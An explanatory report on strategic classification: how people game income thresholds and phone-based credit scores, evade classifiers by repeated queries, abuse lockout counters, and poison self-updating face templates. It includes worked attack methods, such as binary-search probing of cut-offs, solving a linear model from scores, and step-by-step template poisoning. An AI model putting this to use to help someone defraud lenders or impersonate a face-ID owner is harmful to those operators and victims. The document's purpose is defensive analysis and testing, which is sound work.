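Everyone who earns between $3,000 and $4,000 declares exactly $4,000, because exaggerating further would be harder and gain them nothing. A cluster of declared incomes just above a threshold is therefore a warning sign for the bank.

The bank could respond by raising the threshold to $5,000. Then only people who truly earn $4,000 or more find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, so the bank lends to the people it originally wanted. But an applicant who earns $4,300 has to exaggerate by $700, at a cost of $140, or the bank will refuse her a loan she deserves.

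Even this unfair remedy works only if everyone faces the same cost for exaggerating. Suppose some applicants are better liars and pay only $10 for each $100 of exaggeration. They can overstate their income by $2,000, so one who earns $3,100 clears the new threshold while an honest applicant who earns $4,300 doesn't. No single threshold can accept the honest applicant and reject the one who exaggerates.

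Researchers usually deal with feature changes by anticipating them during training. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) describes how developers calculate each person's best response to a candidate model, count the model's errors on the changed features instead of the original ones, and choose the model with the fewest errors. The paper calls the best response "idealised", and the method is only as reliable as its assumptions about what people want, what they know and how much money or effort each change takes.

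The theory also applies only to features that can still change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) limits its model to choices that people make in anticipation of the rule, such as whether to comply with tax law, and excludes past events, such as crimes already committed.

### Gaming a feature and really improving

In the bank example, customers responded to the rule by exaggerating their incomes, which fooled the bank. A customer who responds by taking a second job and really earning $4,000 has the same value in the same field, but she hasn't fooled the bank, because the extra income also makes her more likely to repay.

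When a user changes a feature, whether the classifier's output stays accurate depends on whether the true answer changes too. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives the example of a student who studies to do well in a test. Studying raises both her score and her knowledge, so the score remains a fair measure. Drawing on a beard, however, changes a classifier's estimate of someone's age without changing their real age.

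Some behaviour is harder to classify as either manipulation or real improvement. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people listed qualifying for larger loans among their top five reasons for saving in digital accounts. Someone who builds up savings for this reason has money to cover a bad month and may well be a safer borrower. Someone who borrows from a cousin for a day to inflate her balance is not a safer borrower, but the lender may see the same balance in both cases. If the lender ignored savings because customers can change them, it would prevent this trick but also remove a reason to save.

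### Measuring manipulation costs in Kenya

Most work on strategic classification is theoretical and assumes how hard it is for people to change their features. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment that measured this. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that score people on how they use their phones, and customers learn which habits raise their loan limit. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid rewards instead.

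The researchers recruited 1,557 adult smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded their calls, texts, battery level, app use and other behaviour. Each week the app set a challenge, and the researchers paid any reward through mobile money. In some weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour, so the researchers could measure what each person normally did. In other weeks the app paid for one kind of behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, so they could attribute differences in behaviour to the payment.

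To turn these responses into costs, they assumed that each further step away from the natural level is more trouble than the last. If a person naturally sends x texts a week and sends x′ instead, the cost is (c/2)(x′ − x)², where c is larger for behaviour that is harder to change. With a reward of β cents per text, she goes on until the next text is as much trouble as it earns. The trouble of one more text is c(x′ − x), and setting this equal to β gives her best response:

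x′ = x + β/c

A bigger response to a given price means a smaller c. The table shows some of the estimates and the weekly response they imply when each unit earns one cent.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra units per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text her | 6.04 | 0.2 |

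The order is plausible because texts take little effort, calls take time, and getting more people to write requires their cooperation. The exact values are much less certain. In a simpler analysis of the same experiment, a one-cent reward produced 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16, so the true response could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to more than 50.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of what the researchers call gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. If everyone were equally able, they would all shift by the same amount and the rule could subtract it, although much effort would still be wasted. Unequal ability does more harm, as it did with the better liars at the bank, because a high score may then reflect either the right characteristics or a talent for gaming.

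People's guesses were a weak substitute for measuring the costs. The researchers asked 171 people, some of them experts, how Kenyans would respond to rewards for each behaviour, and the correlation between their guesses and the measured costs was only 0.30.

### The manipulation-aware rule against the ordinary one

In the last stage, the researchers compared two rules for predicting a person's characteristics, such as income, from phone use. The ordinary rule was fitted with LASSO, a common method that keeps only a few useful features. The manipulation-aware rule used the measured costs to account for how people would respond.

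For income, the ordinary rule added 0.625 cents to the payment for every call a person made and subtracted 0.395 cents for every text they sent, because people with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. The manipulation-aware rule kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents and added a deduction of 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, which people find somewhat harder to change.

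Participants could then earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a high income or some other characteristic. Some saw only the goal, while others also saw the formula and had a calculator that showed what each change would earn. The table gives the typical error of the payments in dollars, over all the characteristics. The error is the difference between what a person was paid and what their real characteristic would have earned.

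| Situation | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Without manipulation, the ordinary rule was slightly better because it made full use of the texts. Once people could see the formula, the manipulation-aware rule's error was 11% smaller, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, its error was 5% smaller, which could have been due to chance.

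Björkegren and colleagues measured how much worse a rule performs when people can see it. Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. If a lender replaced a hidden ordinary rule with a disclosed manipulation-aware one, error would rise by only 9.3%. The manipulation-aware rule performed 11% worse when disclosed than when hidden.

The gains may be smaller elsewhere, because Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) chose characteristics for which the two rules differed enough to be worth comparing. In the paper's online appendix, they acknowledge that this favours cases where manipulation matters more. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Payments rose smoothly with behaviour, whereas a loan decision usually has a threshold at which a small change in behaviour secures the whole loan.

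### Why not drop the feature or retrain?

Deleting every feature that users can easily change is a simpler defence, but it often discards useful information. In the Kenyan data, average battery level was among the best predictors and also among the easier ones to manipulate. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated this defence, it made the rules harder to manipulate but in some cases less accurate, and the manipulation-aware rule did better. Similarly, an age-estimation model that ignored facial hair would be harder to fool but might be worse at recognising honest adults.

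Another common defence is to retrain the model on the changed behaviour. A simulation in the same paper tested this with three features, the most informative of which was also the easiest to manipulate. The first rule gave that feature a weight of about 3, and people exploited it. The feature looked useless in the resulting data, so the retrained rule gave it almost no weight. People then stopped manipulating it, it became informative again, and the third rule restored its weight to about 3. The weights were still swinging after a thousand rounds. Each rule had an error between 0.25 and 1.9 on its training data, but over 1,000 once people responded to it. The manipulation-aware rule had an error of about 7 in both situations.

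These numbers were chosen to make manipulation matter a great deal. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds and then got worse, slightly for income and more seriously for intelligence.

### Do people respond as the theory assumes?

The Kenyan results support parts of the theory. Larger rewards led to roughly proportionally larger changes, as the cost formula predicts. When participants saw the formula for a characteristic, about three quarters of the estimated shifts in behaviour were in the rewarded direction, although only 17% of all the shifts were both in that direction and statistically significant. When participants didn't see the formula, most shifts were in the wrong direction, so users who don't know it need another way to learn what works.

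The theory was much less accurate about how much manipulation would raise the error. It predicted that the ordinary rule's error would rise to $7.78 when people saw the formula, but it rose only to $4.64. For the manipulation-aware rule, the prediction of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13. Participants evidently exploited the weaker rule far less than people maximizing their payoff would have. Each challenge lasted only a week and paid at most $10, so people with more time, larger stakes or advice from friends might come closer to the prediction.

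Participants also responded less to deductions than to rewards. We would expect the opposite if people cared more about losses than gains, but participants may have had less room to respond to deductions, since someone who makes three calls a week can't cut down by more than three.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) goes further and argues, citing Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) and Xie and colleagues (2025), that the way people manipulate features differs substantially from the rational model. It proposes a model based on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and misjudge probabilities. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compares the theory with responses generated by language models. This is cheaper than an experiment, but it is not evidence of what people do without a language model's help.

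The best response is therefore more useful to an operator as a stress test than as a forecast. An operator can use it to identify a rule that would fail badly if users worked out how to exploit it, even if most never do. In Kenya, it correctly showed that the ordinary rule was the more vulnerable of the two, but it predicted about four times the actual rise in that rule's error.

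## How much can a user learn by trial and error?

The participants in Nairobi who saw the formula could calculate what to change. Most people judged by a classifier never see its formula, but they can learn about it by probing, which means submitting varied inputs (called queries) and comparing the answers. After ten queries, a user may know almost nothing about the rule or nearly everything, depending on what the system returns.

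### What one answer reveals

Suppose a lender passes everyone who declares savings above a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1,000 dollars. A user who enters 500 halves the range, because a pass puts the cut-off below 500 and a refusal puts it above. Entering the midpoint of the remaining range halves it again. Three answers leave a range of 1,000/2³, or 125 dollars, and ten leave 1,000/2¹⁰, or just under 1 dollar. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, note that no other search does better in the worst case.

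An exact score reveals far more. In a linear model with d features, the score is

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where the x's are the user's features, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. The user doesn't know d + 1 of these numbers, and each exact score gives her one equation. She can therefore solve for the whole model after d + 1 suitable queries, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion*.

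In an invented example, a linear model uses only monthly income and years at the current address. An applicant scores 0.64 if she enters $3,000 and two years, 0.70 if she enters $4,000 and two years, and 0.66 if she enters $3,000 and three years. So each $1,000 of income adds 0.06 to the score, each year adds 0.02, and the constant b must be 0.42. If the threshold is 0.70, she now knows every combination that passes. A model with 20 features would take 21 queries. If the model gave only yes-or-no answers, she would need around ten queries per feature, or about 200 in total.

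Scores also help users who are far from passing. A user whose score rises from 0.41 to 0.44 knows that her last change helped, which she couldn't tell if she saw only that she had been refused both times.

The wording of a reason for refusal determines how much an applicant learns from it. If she reads "Income too low", she learns which feature to change and in which direction, so she doesn't need to test the other 19. If she reads "Income must be at least $4,000", she also learns the cut-off. This is why NIST bars identity services from revealing which details matched.

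### The theory of evasion by queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how many yes-or-no queries an attacker needs to find an input that passes the classifier at the lowest possible cost, or close to it. Cost here means how much the attacker loses by departing from the input he would ideally use, such as the spam message that sells best. It is the sum of aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢ*| over all features, where xᵢ* is the ideal value of feature i, xᵢ is the value he uses and aᵢ is the cost per unit of change. A type of classifier counts as easy to evade if the number of queries needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features, such as its square.

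Linear classifiers with continuous features are easy in this sense. Both the score and the cost are sums over features, so the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as he likes by changing only the feature that moves the score most per unit of cost.

The problem is harder when features are yes-or-no values, such as whether a word appears in an email, because the attacker can change each of them only once. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Yet if all changes count equally, an attacker who doesn't understand the classifier can still efficiently find an input that evades it with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

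Nelson and colleagues extended the result to classifiers for which either the refused or the accepted inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. *Classifier Evasion* reports that the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of features when the refused region is convex. When the accepted region is convex, the best method then known needed a number of queries that grows as the fifth power of the number of features. With 20 features, ignoring constant factors, that means 20 queries in the first case and 3.2 million in the second.

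Even an "easy" classifier can take many queries to attack. Lowd and Meek simulated attacks on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The table gives the median number of queries in the runs that got started.

| Words the attacker could add or remove | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum-entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 English words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| The 1,000 most common | 25,000 | 10,000 |
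| 1,000 chosen at random | 23,000 | 9,000 |

In over half of these runs, the disguised message needed at most 17% more change than the minimum. But 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other failed at the outset because the attacker never found a word that changed the decision. Sending 9,000 test messages by hand is impractical, but Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and say that knowledge of the subject would cut the number considerably. A loan model with six features would also need far fewer.

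The theory assumes the attacker can submit any combination of feature values, which isn't possible when some of them come from a camera. It also assumes the attacker knows which features the model uses. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) made the same assumption in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, where they found on ten datasets that accept-or-reject answers were enough for automated evasion.

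### Why refusals cost more

Counting all queries alike understates the cost of probing a real system. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a refused query can lead to a slower service, a suspended account or a blocked network address, while an accepted one usually has no consequences. They write the attacker's cost as

(all queries × c₀) + (refused queries × c₁)

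where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c₁ is the much larger extra cost of a refusal. If a query costs 10 cents in effort and each refusal costs $20 because the user needs a new account, 20 queries with ten refusals cost $202, of which $200 comes from the refusals.

An attacker can reduce his refusals by making more queries that he expects to pass. Debenedetti and colleagues did this in automated tests, but one version needed at least 350 times as many accepted queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks treat accepted queries as free, which they aren't when there are millions of them. Most applicants can't use this method, because they have what they wanted once the bank approves the loan or the platform opens the account, so all their earlier attempts are refusals.

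### People against a spam filter

Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) studied how well people learn from such answers in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*. They recruited 265 people on Amazon's crowd-work site and gave each one or two editing tasks, 482 in total. In each task, participants saw a spam or phishing email and had 20 submissions to get an edited version past a filter while keeping it close to the original. The filter looked for 500 words and was about 91% accurate on ordinary mail. After each submission, participants learned whether it had passed and, if so, how well it scored. They earned between $1 and $5 per task, depending on their best score.

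The researchers added noise to about half the tasks, chosen at random, by reversing the filter's answer 10% of the time. On a scale from 10 to 100, participants scored 26.87 on average without noise and 20.29 with it. The filter stopped 77% of submissions without noise and 82% with it. Both differences were statistically significant.

The second difference understates how much less the second group had learned about what passes. When most submissions fail, reversing answers at random turns more refusals into passes than passes into refusals. If both groups had edited equally well, the noise would therefore have lowered the share stopped from 77% to about 72%. Assuming that the 82% counts the answers participants actually received, the filter without its noise would have stopped about 90% of what the second group wrote.

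Participants in both groups improved with practice, but those without noise improved faster. After a reversed answer, the odds of failure on the next submission were much higher, and every earlier reversal raised them by a further factor of about 1.5. Noise may also have discouraged participants, since those who faced it made slightly fewer edits per submission. Across the whole experiment, participants spent more time on their next attempt after their score had risen, and less after a run of refusals.

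Ke and colleagues also found that an email was harder to disguise when the filter's word list covered more of its words. They conclude that removing features from a filter, which developers often do to keep a model simple, can make it easier to evade. This is plausible, because only words on the list affect the filter's decision, so a shorter list leaves a spammer fewer words to disguise. But the study compared ten emails under the same filter and did not retrain it with fewer words. The emails may also have differed in other ways that made some harder to disguise.

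The participants were crowd workers playing for a few dollars, and they made most of their edits by hand in a text box. A professional spammer would have more practice and could send far more than 20 messages.

### What friends learn together

Teenagers facing age checks learn from others, unlike the participants in that experiment, who each worked alone. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* draws on five focus groups with 15 young people aged 12 to 16, held in Australia between December 2025 and February 2026, just after the under-16 ban began. It reports that tricks spread through friends, conversations at school, social media feeds, online searches and rumour. One 15-year-old boy had heard online that mascara could pass for facial hair and that the check "automatically thinks they're an adult". A 13-year-old girl had opened a spare account before the ban in case she lost her first.

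A cap on attempts per account therefore limits what one person can learn, but not what a group can. In the savings example, a lone user with three attempts can narrow the cut-off only to a range of 125. If she shares that range with a friend, the friend can narrow it further, and after four friends have used three attempts each, they know the cut-off to within 25 cents.

A trick that works for one user helps another only if the classifier treats them alike. A cut-off for declared savings is the same for everyone, but a drawn-on beard that works for one boy may not work for his friend, whose estimated age without it is different. The focus groups also can't establish how often the rumours were true, and fifteen volunteers recruited through school newsletters are too small a sample to estimate how common any trick is. The British survey also suggested that users learn tricks from friends.

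Adults also pool answers. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German project that collected donated credit records from the public to reconstruct the secret scoring formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA.

### Does hiding the rule help the operator?

Ghalme and colleagues show that hiding the rule to prevent manipulation can increase the operator's own errors. They define the price of opacity as the error rate when users respond to their best guess at the rule, minus the error rate when users respond to the true rule. If it is positive, the operator would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

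The bank that raised its income threshold to $5,000 shows how this can happen. It wanted to lend to people earning $4,000 or more, and it relied on them to exaggerate by up to $1,000. Suppose the bank keeps the threshold secret and everyone guesses that it is $4,900. People who earn between $4,000 and $4,900 declare $4,900, and those who earn between $4,900 and $5,000 expect to pass without exaggerating. The bank refuses both groups. A guess that is wrong by $100 therefore excludes everyone who earns between $4,000 and $5,000, all of whom the bank wanted as customers.

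Ghalme and colleagues simulated loan applicants trying to infer a lender's unpublished rule, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American site where individuals lend to each other. Each applicant saw the features and outcomes of some other applicants, inferred a rule from them and changed her own features to suit it. The lender's error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than with a published rule when applicants saw only a few cases, and about 4 points higher when they saw 4,096.

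Applicants with few connections did worst, because they had few cases to learn from. One simulated applicant would have got her loan with her original details. But nearly everyone she knew had been turned down, so she changed her details, and the lender refused her.

The simulation is limited because it measured accuracy against Prosper's own risk grades rather than actual repayment, and because the lender had trained its rule for applicants who knew it exactly. A lender that could predict its applicants' wrong guesses about the rule could allow for them. Hiding the rule can also make the lender more accurate, as it did in one of the paper's artificial datasets.

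It was also negative in the Kenyan experiment, where both rules performed better when hidden than when disclosed. But the rewards there had no threshold that people could narrowly miss. Secrecy is probably riskier for an operator that has raised its threshold to allow for gaming than for one that hasn't.

Hiding a classifier's rule can lead to more mistakes when the rule is updated often. In the model of *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), users can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In this model, hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case limit on the operator's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is higher if users give more weight to old rules. With γ at 0.9, the limit is ten times higher, though the actual increase in mistakes may be smaller.

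An operator can also publish part of the rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study systems that announce a set of possible rules and privately use one of them. A bank might say that its threshold is between $4,500 and $5,000. An applicant who wants to be certain of passing has to reach $5,000, and people who find that too hard won't try. Hikri and Rosenfeld find that accuracy is generally best with partial disclosure. But for any given rule, adding more possibilities can only make it harder for qualified people to be sure they pass. The results also depend on simulated users who all prepare for the worst case, and real applicants may prefer to take a chance.

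### Giving users less to learn from

Operators can slow users' learning in several ways, all of which also affect people who aren't probing the classifier. Ghalme and colleagues note that the public still debates whether people have a legal and ethical right to understand the reasoning behind automated decisions. Whatever the law requires in a given country, people need to be able to find out why they failed in order to correct mistakes in their files.

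A cap on retries gives users fewer answers to learn from, but it hurts honest users with bad cameras or unusual faces. The cap does not by itself prevent the operator from fully explaining a refusal, and a wrongly refused person needs that explanation more when fewer attempts are allowed.

Replacing a score with a pass or fail would force the applicant in the two-feature example to search for what she had calculated from three queries. But it would also limit what the operator can explain to honest applicants, including those who would have used the information to improve. A reasonable compromise is to be specific about features that are hard to fake and vague about the rest. "Your credit file shows two missed payments" lets someone dispute an error or pay off a debt, and does little to help a cheat because the bureau holds the record. "Your declared income is $600 too low" tells a cheat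 how much to add to the income he declares.

Delaying answers slows a step-by-step search without changing what each answer reveals. If answers take a day, one person needs ten days to find the hidden savings cut-off. Ten friends who each submit a different amount every day can find it in three, because each day's answers cut the remaining range to an eleventh. Every honest applicant also waits a day for a decision, which matters much more to someone whose rent is due than to someone opening a social media account. Delay therefore seems most useful after a refusal, when the operator already has some reason for caution.

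Randomising decisions makes each answer less reliable. This clearly hindered people in the spam experiment, but Ke and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes the filter less accurate. In the invented loan example from the first section, with a threshold of 0.70, reversing one decision in ten would raise false rejections from 45 to 126 and false acceptances from 8 to about 16. A bank would struggle to justify wrongly rejecting 81 more people.

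Choosing at random between two good rules does less damage than reversing answers. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, let the operator publish two rules and pick one at random for each decision. A user who can satisfy only one of them passes half the time, which may not be worth the effort. On three datasets with simulated users, a mixture of two decision trees made fewer errors than the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. A secret fixed rule could make even fewer errors while users acted alone, but it lost its advantage once they pooled a few observations. Pooling did not affect the mixture's advantage, because users already knew both rules.

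Retries weaken this defence. If the system makes a new random choice each time, a user who satisfies one of the two rules has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. To prevent this, the operator would have to make one lasting choice per person, which again requires recognising people who come back under another name. Two applicants with identical records can also get different decisions, and the operator could truthfully explain the difference only as chance. *Classifier Evasion* left open whether randomisation provably increases the number of queries an attacker needs. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports earlier work which found that the best policy tended to be either randomising uniformly, without regard to accuracy, or not randomising at all.

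Finally, an operator can look for related queries, such as a dozen applications from one phone that differ only in income. This targets probing more directly and doesn't change the answers most users get. It works less well when friends split the applications among their own phones. A list of known bad inputs is also easy to avoid. Sethi and Kantardzic found such blacklists ineffective against attackers who had learned enough about a model to vary their inputs widely.

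Detection also catches honest people who fix a typing error, compare loan sizes or share a tablet with their family. Suppose 50 of 10,000 applicants are probing, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 40 people who are probing and about 100 who aren't. Blocking everyone it flags would mostly block honest customers, so it makes more sense to send flagged applicants to a different check or a human reviewer, and to tell them why.

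## Can repeated behaviour change the model or its record of a user?

Most classifiers that judge people rely on some stored record of earlier activity. For example, a detector can flag a dozen applications from one phone only if the system has recorded the earlier ones. Repeated behaviour can alter a count of failures, the stored description of a face, or the examples developers use to train the next model. The change affects later decisions, sometimes about other people.

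### Treating failures as evidence of fraud

Fraud models often use the number of checks a user has recently failed, because impostors fail more often than honest users. But failure rates also vary among honest users. If failures are independent, an honest user who fails 5% of attempts has a 0.05³, or 0.0125%, chance of failing three in a row. For an honest user with a poor camera who fails 40% of attempts, the chance is 0.4³, or 6.4%, about 500 times as high.

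Suppose a service has 10,000 users: 9,480 ordinary users who fail 5% of their checks, 500 with poor cameras who fail 40%, and 20 impostors who fail 95%. If everyone takes three checks, about 50 people fail all three. About 17 of them are impostors, 32 have poor cameras and one is an ordinary user, so roughly two thirds are honest. A model that uses only the number of failures must treat all 50 alike.

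The operator's response to failures can cause more failures. Suppose a payment app asks for a face check on one payment in ten, and each customer makes 30 payments a month. If a customer fails three checks in a month, the app checks every payment the next month. That customer then faces 30 checks instead of about three, and so has more chances to fail.

| | Customer who fails 5% of checks | Customer who fails 40% of checks |
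|---|---|---|
| Chance of triggering extra checks in a normal month | 0.0125% | 6.4% |
| Expected failures in a month with 30 checks | 1.5 | 12 |
| Chance of fewer than three failures in that month | 81% | 0.005% |

The ordinary customer rarely triggers the extra checks, and if she does, she is usually back to normal a month later. The customer with the poor camera has a 55% chance of triggering them within a year, and after that she almost never returns to normal. Her camera is no worse, but her record now shows about 12 failures a month, which looks worse than the record of an impostor who took three checks and failed them all.

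Dividing failures by checks would remove this effect, since her failure rate is 40% whether she takes three checks or 30. The operator could also stop counting checks that the rule itself triggered. Either change would stop the system from adding to the evidence against her, though she would still look different from an ordinary customer.

Businesses can acquire a bad record in the same way. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*, a guide from the payment processor, describes criminals who use scripts to try stolen card numbers on a shop's website and find out which still work. The banks that issued the cards then see many declined payments from that shop. They may treat all its payments as riskier and decline more payments from honest customers, even after the attack has ended. A shop can also damage its own record by retrying failed payments too often, because this can look like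 card testing.

According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, the company's sign-in service classifies an internet address as malicious when many sign-ins from it fail because of wrong credentials. One person's failed sign-ins can therefore also raise the risk rating of everyone else who shares the internet connection, for example in an office or school.

### Locking somebody else out

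If failed logins count against an account, a stranger who knows the username can lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. In an example from SecureAuth's *Password Throttling configuration guide*, five failures at 1:00 pm block the user until 1:05 pm. A script that sent five wrong passwords every five minutes, or 1,440 a day, could keep the owner out almost all the time. Administrators can instead choose a lock that lasts until one of them removes it, in which case five wrong passwords keep the owner out until then.

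Automatic lockouts are usually temporary because of the danger of such attacks, according to the federal security control quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7*. Raising the limit on failed attempts helps less than it seems to, because a script can make 100 attempts almost as easily as five. Once an account reaches the limit of 100 in NIST's guidelines, the service must disable the password or device, and the owner has to link it to the account again.

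Resetting the count of failed logins after a successful one, as NIST recommends, can't help an owner who is already locked out. *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020) is an anonymous user's request to ARIN, which manages internet addresses in North America and was locking accounts after five failed logins at the time. The request points to two other techniques that NIST has recommended, a puzzle that is hard for scripts to solve and a waiting time that grows after each failure.

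Microsoft's smart lockout, a feature for business accounts, tries to separate the owner's failed sign-ins from a stranger's by counting failures from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately. A stranger who makes ten wrong guesses from another country uses up the allowance for unfamiliar locations, but the owner can still sign in from her office. She may have trouble signing in when she travels, and Microsoft does not guarantee that a genuine user is never locked out. If she is locked out, she can choose "I forgot my password", reset it and get in at once. If she chooses "I know my password", she stays locked out until the lockout ends or she changes the password.

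### Replaying a user who fails

Operators can look for these faults before release with a scripted user who fails a check n times. The tester records the user's score before the script runs, after each failure, after a success and at intervals over the following weeks. He does the same for other accounts that share the phone, the internet address or the payment card. Here is an invented result for a service that refuses anyone who scores below 0.70:

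| Point in the script | Account that failed | Second account on the same phone |
|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| After one failure | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| After three failures | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| After five failures | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| After a success | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 24 hours later | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 30 days later | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The first account recovers as soon as its user passes a check, but the service refuses the second account for up to 30 days, even though its owner never failed a check. Testing only the first account would not have revealed this. The tester can then repeat the script from an unfamiliar phone to see whether a stranger could lower the owner's score by the same amount.

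In each replay, the scripted user's behaviour should also depend on the system's responses. A user scripted to fail exactly three times can't reveal the trap in the payment app, because the trap appears only when the app's extra checks cause further failures. The tester needs to simulate several months of a user failing 40% of whatever checks the app asks for.

Some details can make such a test misleading. Microsoft's lockout does not count a wrong password that matches one of the last three, so a script that keeps sending the same wrong password will never trigger it. Copes's *Password authentication* describes a counter that works during development but fails once four servers share the traffic, because each server receives only a quarter of the attempts and none reaches the limit. Copes recommends sending many requests at once from a script instead of submitting the form by hand.

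### Templates that update themselves

Face recognition on a phone compares each new capture with a template, a mathematical description of the owner's face that the phone stores at enrolment. Some systems update the template during use because faces change. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways Face ID does this. After a successful match, the phone may keep the description from the new capture and use it for a limited number of further matches. If a match fails but comes close enough, and the user immediately enters the correct passcode, the phone takes another capture and adds its description to the enrolled data. It discards that addition after a limited number of matches, or sooner if the user stops matching it or resets Face ID.

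This lets the phone recognise an owner who has shaved off his beard. But entering the passcode only proves that the person knows it. A brother who looks like the owner and knows his passcode could satisfy both conditions, and his face might then become part of the record. He gains little at first, because he could already unlock the phone with the passcode. If the owner later changed the passcode, however, the brother might still be able to unlock the phone with his face, since Apple does not list a passcode change among the events that delete the added description.

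An attacker can also try to move a user's template towards his own face. *Poisoning adaptive biometric systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) showed that gradual poisoning could mislead a simple face verifier that updated itself, so that the attacker could either impersonate a person or cause the system to refuse her. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to systems that store several templates per person and to attackers who know less about the system.

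A simplified example shows how this works. Put all faces on a line, with the owner's ten enrolled samples at 0 and the attacker's face at 1.5. The system compares each new face with the average of its stored samples, accepts anything within a distance of 1, and stores whatever it accepts. The attacker disguises himself so that he appears at 1, just close enough. The average of the 11 samples is now 1/11, or 0.09, so he can next appear at 1.09, which moves the average by a further 1/12. After seven such samples the average is

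1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/17 = 0.51

The attacker's undisguised face is now 0.99 from the average, and the system accepts it. The owner's face is 0.51 away, so she still gets in and notices nothing. If the system compared each new face with the closest stored sample instead of the average, the attacker would need only one disguised sample at 1, because the attacker's own face is 0.5 from it.

In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) tested a realistic version of this attack on three face-recognition networks. They simulated attackers who had one photograph of the victim and wore coloured glasses. At each step, the attacker redesigned the glasses so that the network would treat the attacker's face as slightly more similar to the victim's. They counted the attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the photographs of the attacker without glasses. The table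 gives the results for one network, FaceNet, over 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims.

| New face compared with | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the stored samples | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| The closest stored sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |

These figures are for an attacker who knows which network the system uses. When the attacker had to design the glasses using a different network, about 15% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts. The success rate was low mainly because the system rejected the disguised faces from the start.

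The rates at which the system rejected the victim or accepted other strangers hardly changed during the attack, so a tester who checked only these average error rates after each update would find nothing wrong. In the earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, however, the victim was rejected more than 90% of the time after ten poisoned samples. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of enrolled samples and to whether the system discards old ones.

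The risk to current phones is hard to judge. The researchers added the glasses to the photographs digitally instead of having people wear them in front of a camera, and they did not test Face ID. Their simulated system also kept every accepted sample permanently, whereas Apple limits how long the phone uses new data.

### Defending and testing a changing template

Lovisotto and colleagues propose a defence based on the direction of change. Poisoned samples all pull the template towards the attacker's face, while honest changes should be more varied. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the template's average and two successive new samples, their similarity in direction is

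cos θ = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (|Δ₁| |Δ₂|)

This measure is 1 when both samples differ from the average in exactly the same direction, and 0 when their directions are unrelated. If the value is high, the system removes the suspicious samples. In the experiment, this caught more than 99% of attacks at the second poisoned sample. At that point, the system was still accepting fewer than 6% of the attacker's ordinary photographs.

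But some honest changes also go in a consistent direction. When the threshold was set so that the detector missed poisoned updates at the same rate as it flagged honest ones, that rate was between 4% and 8% for changes in age, pose or facial hair, and between 11% and 15% for glasses and sunglasses. The researchers did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might hide the direction by mixing random changes with slow ones, as Wang (2020) did in "frog-boiling" attacks on systems that recognise people by their typing.

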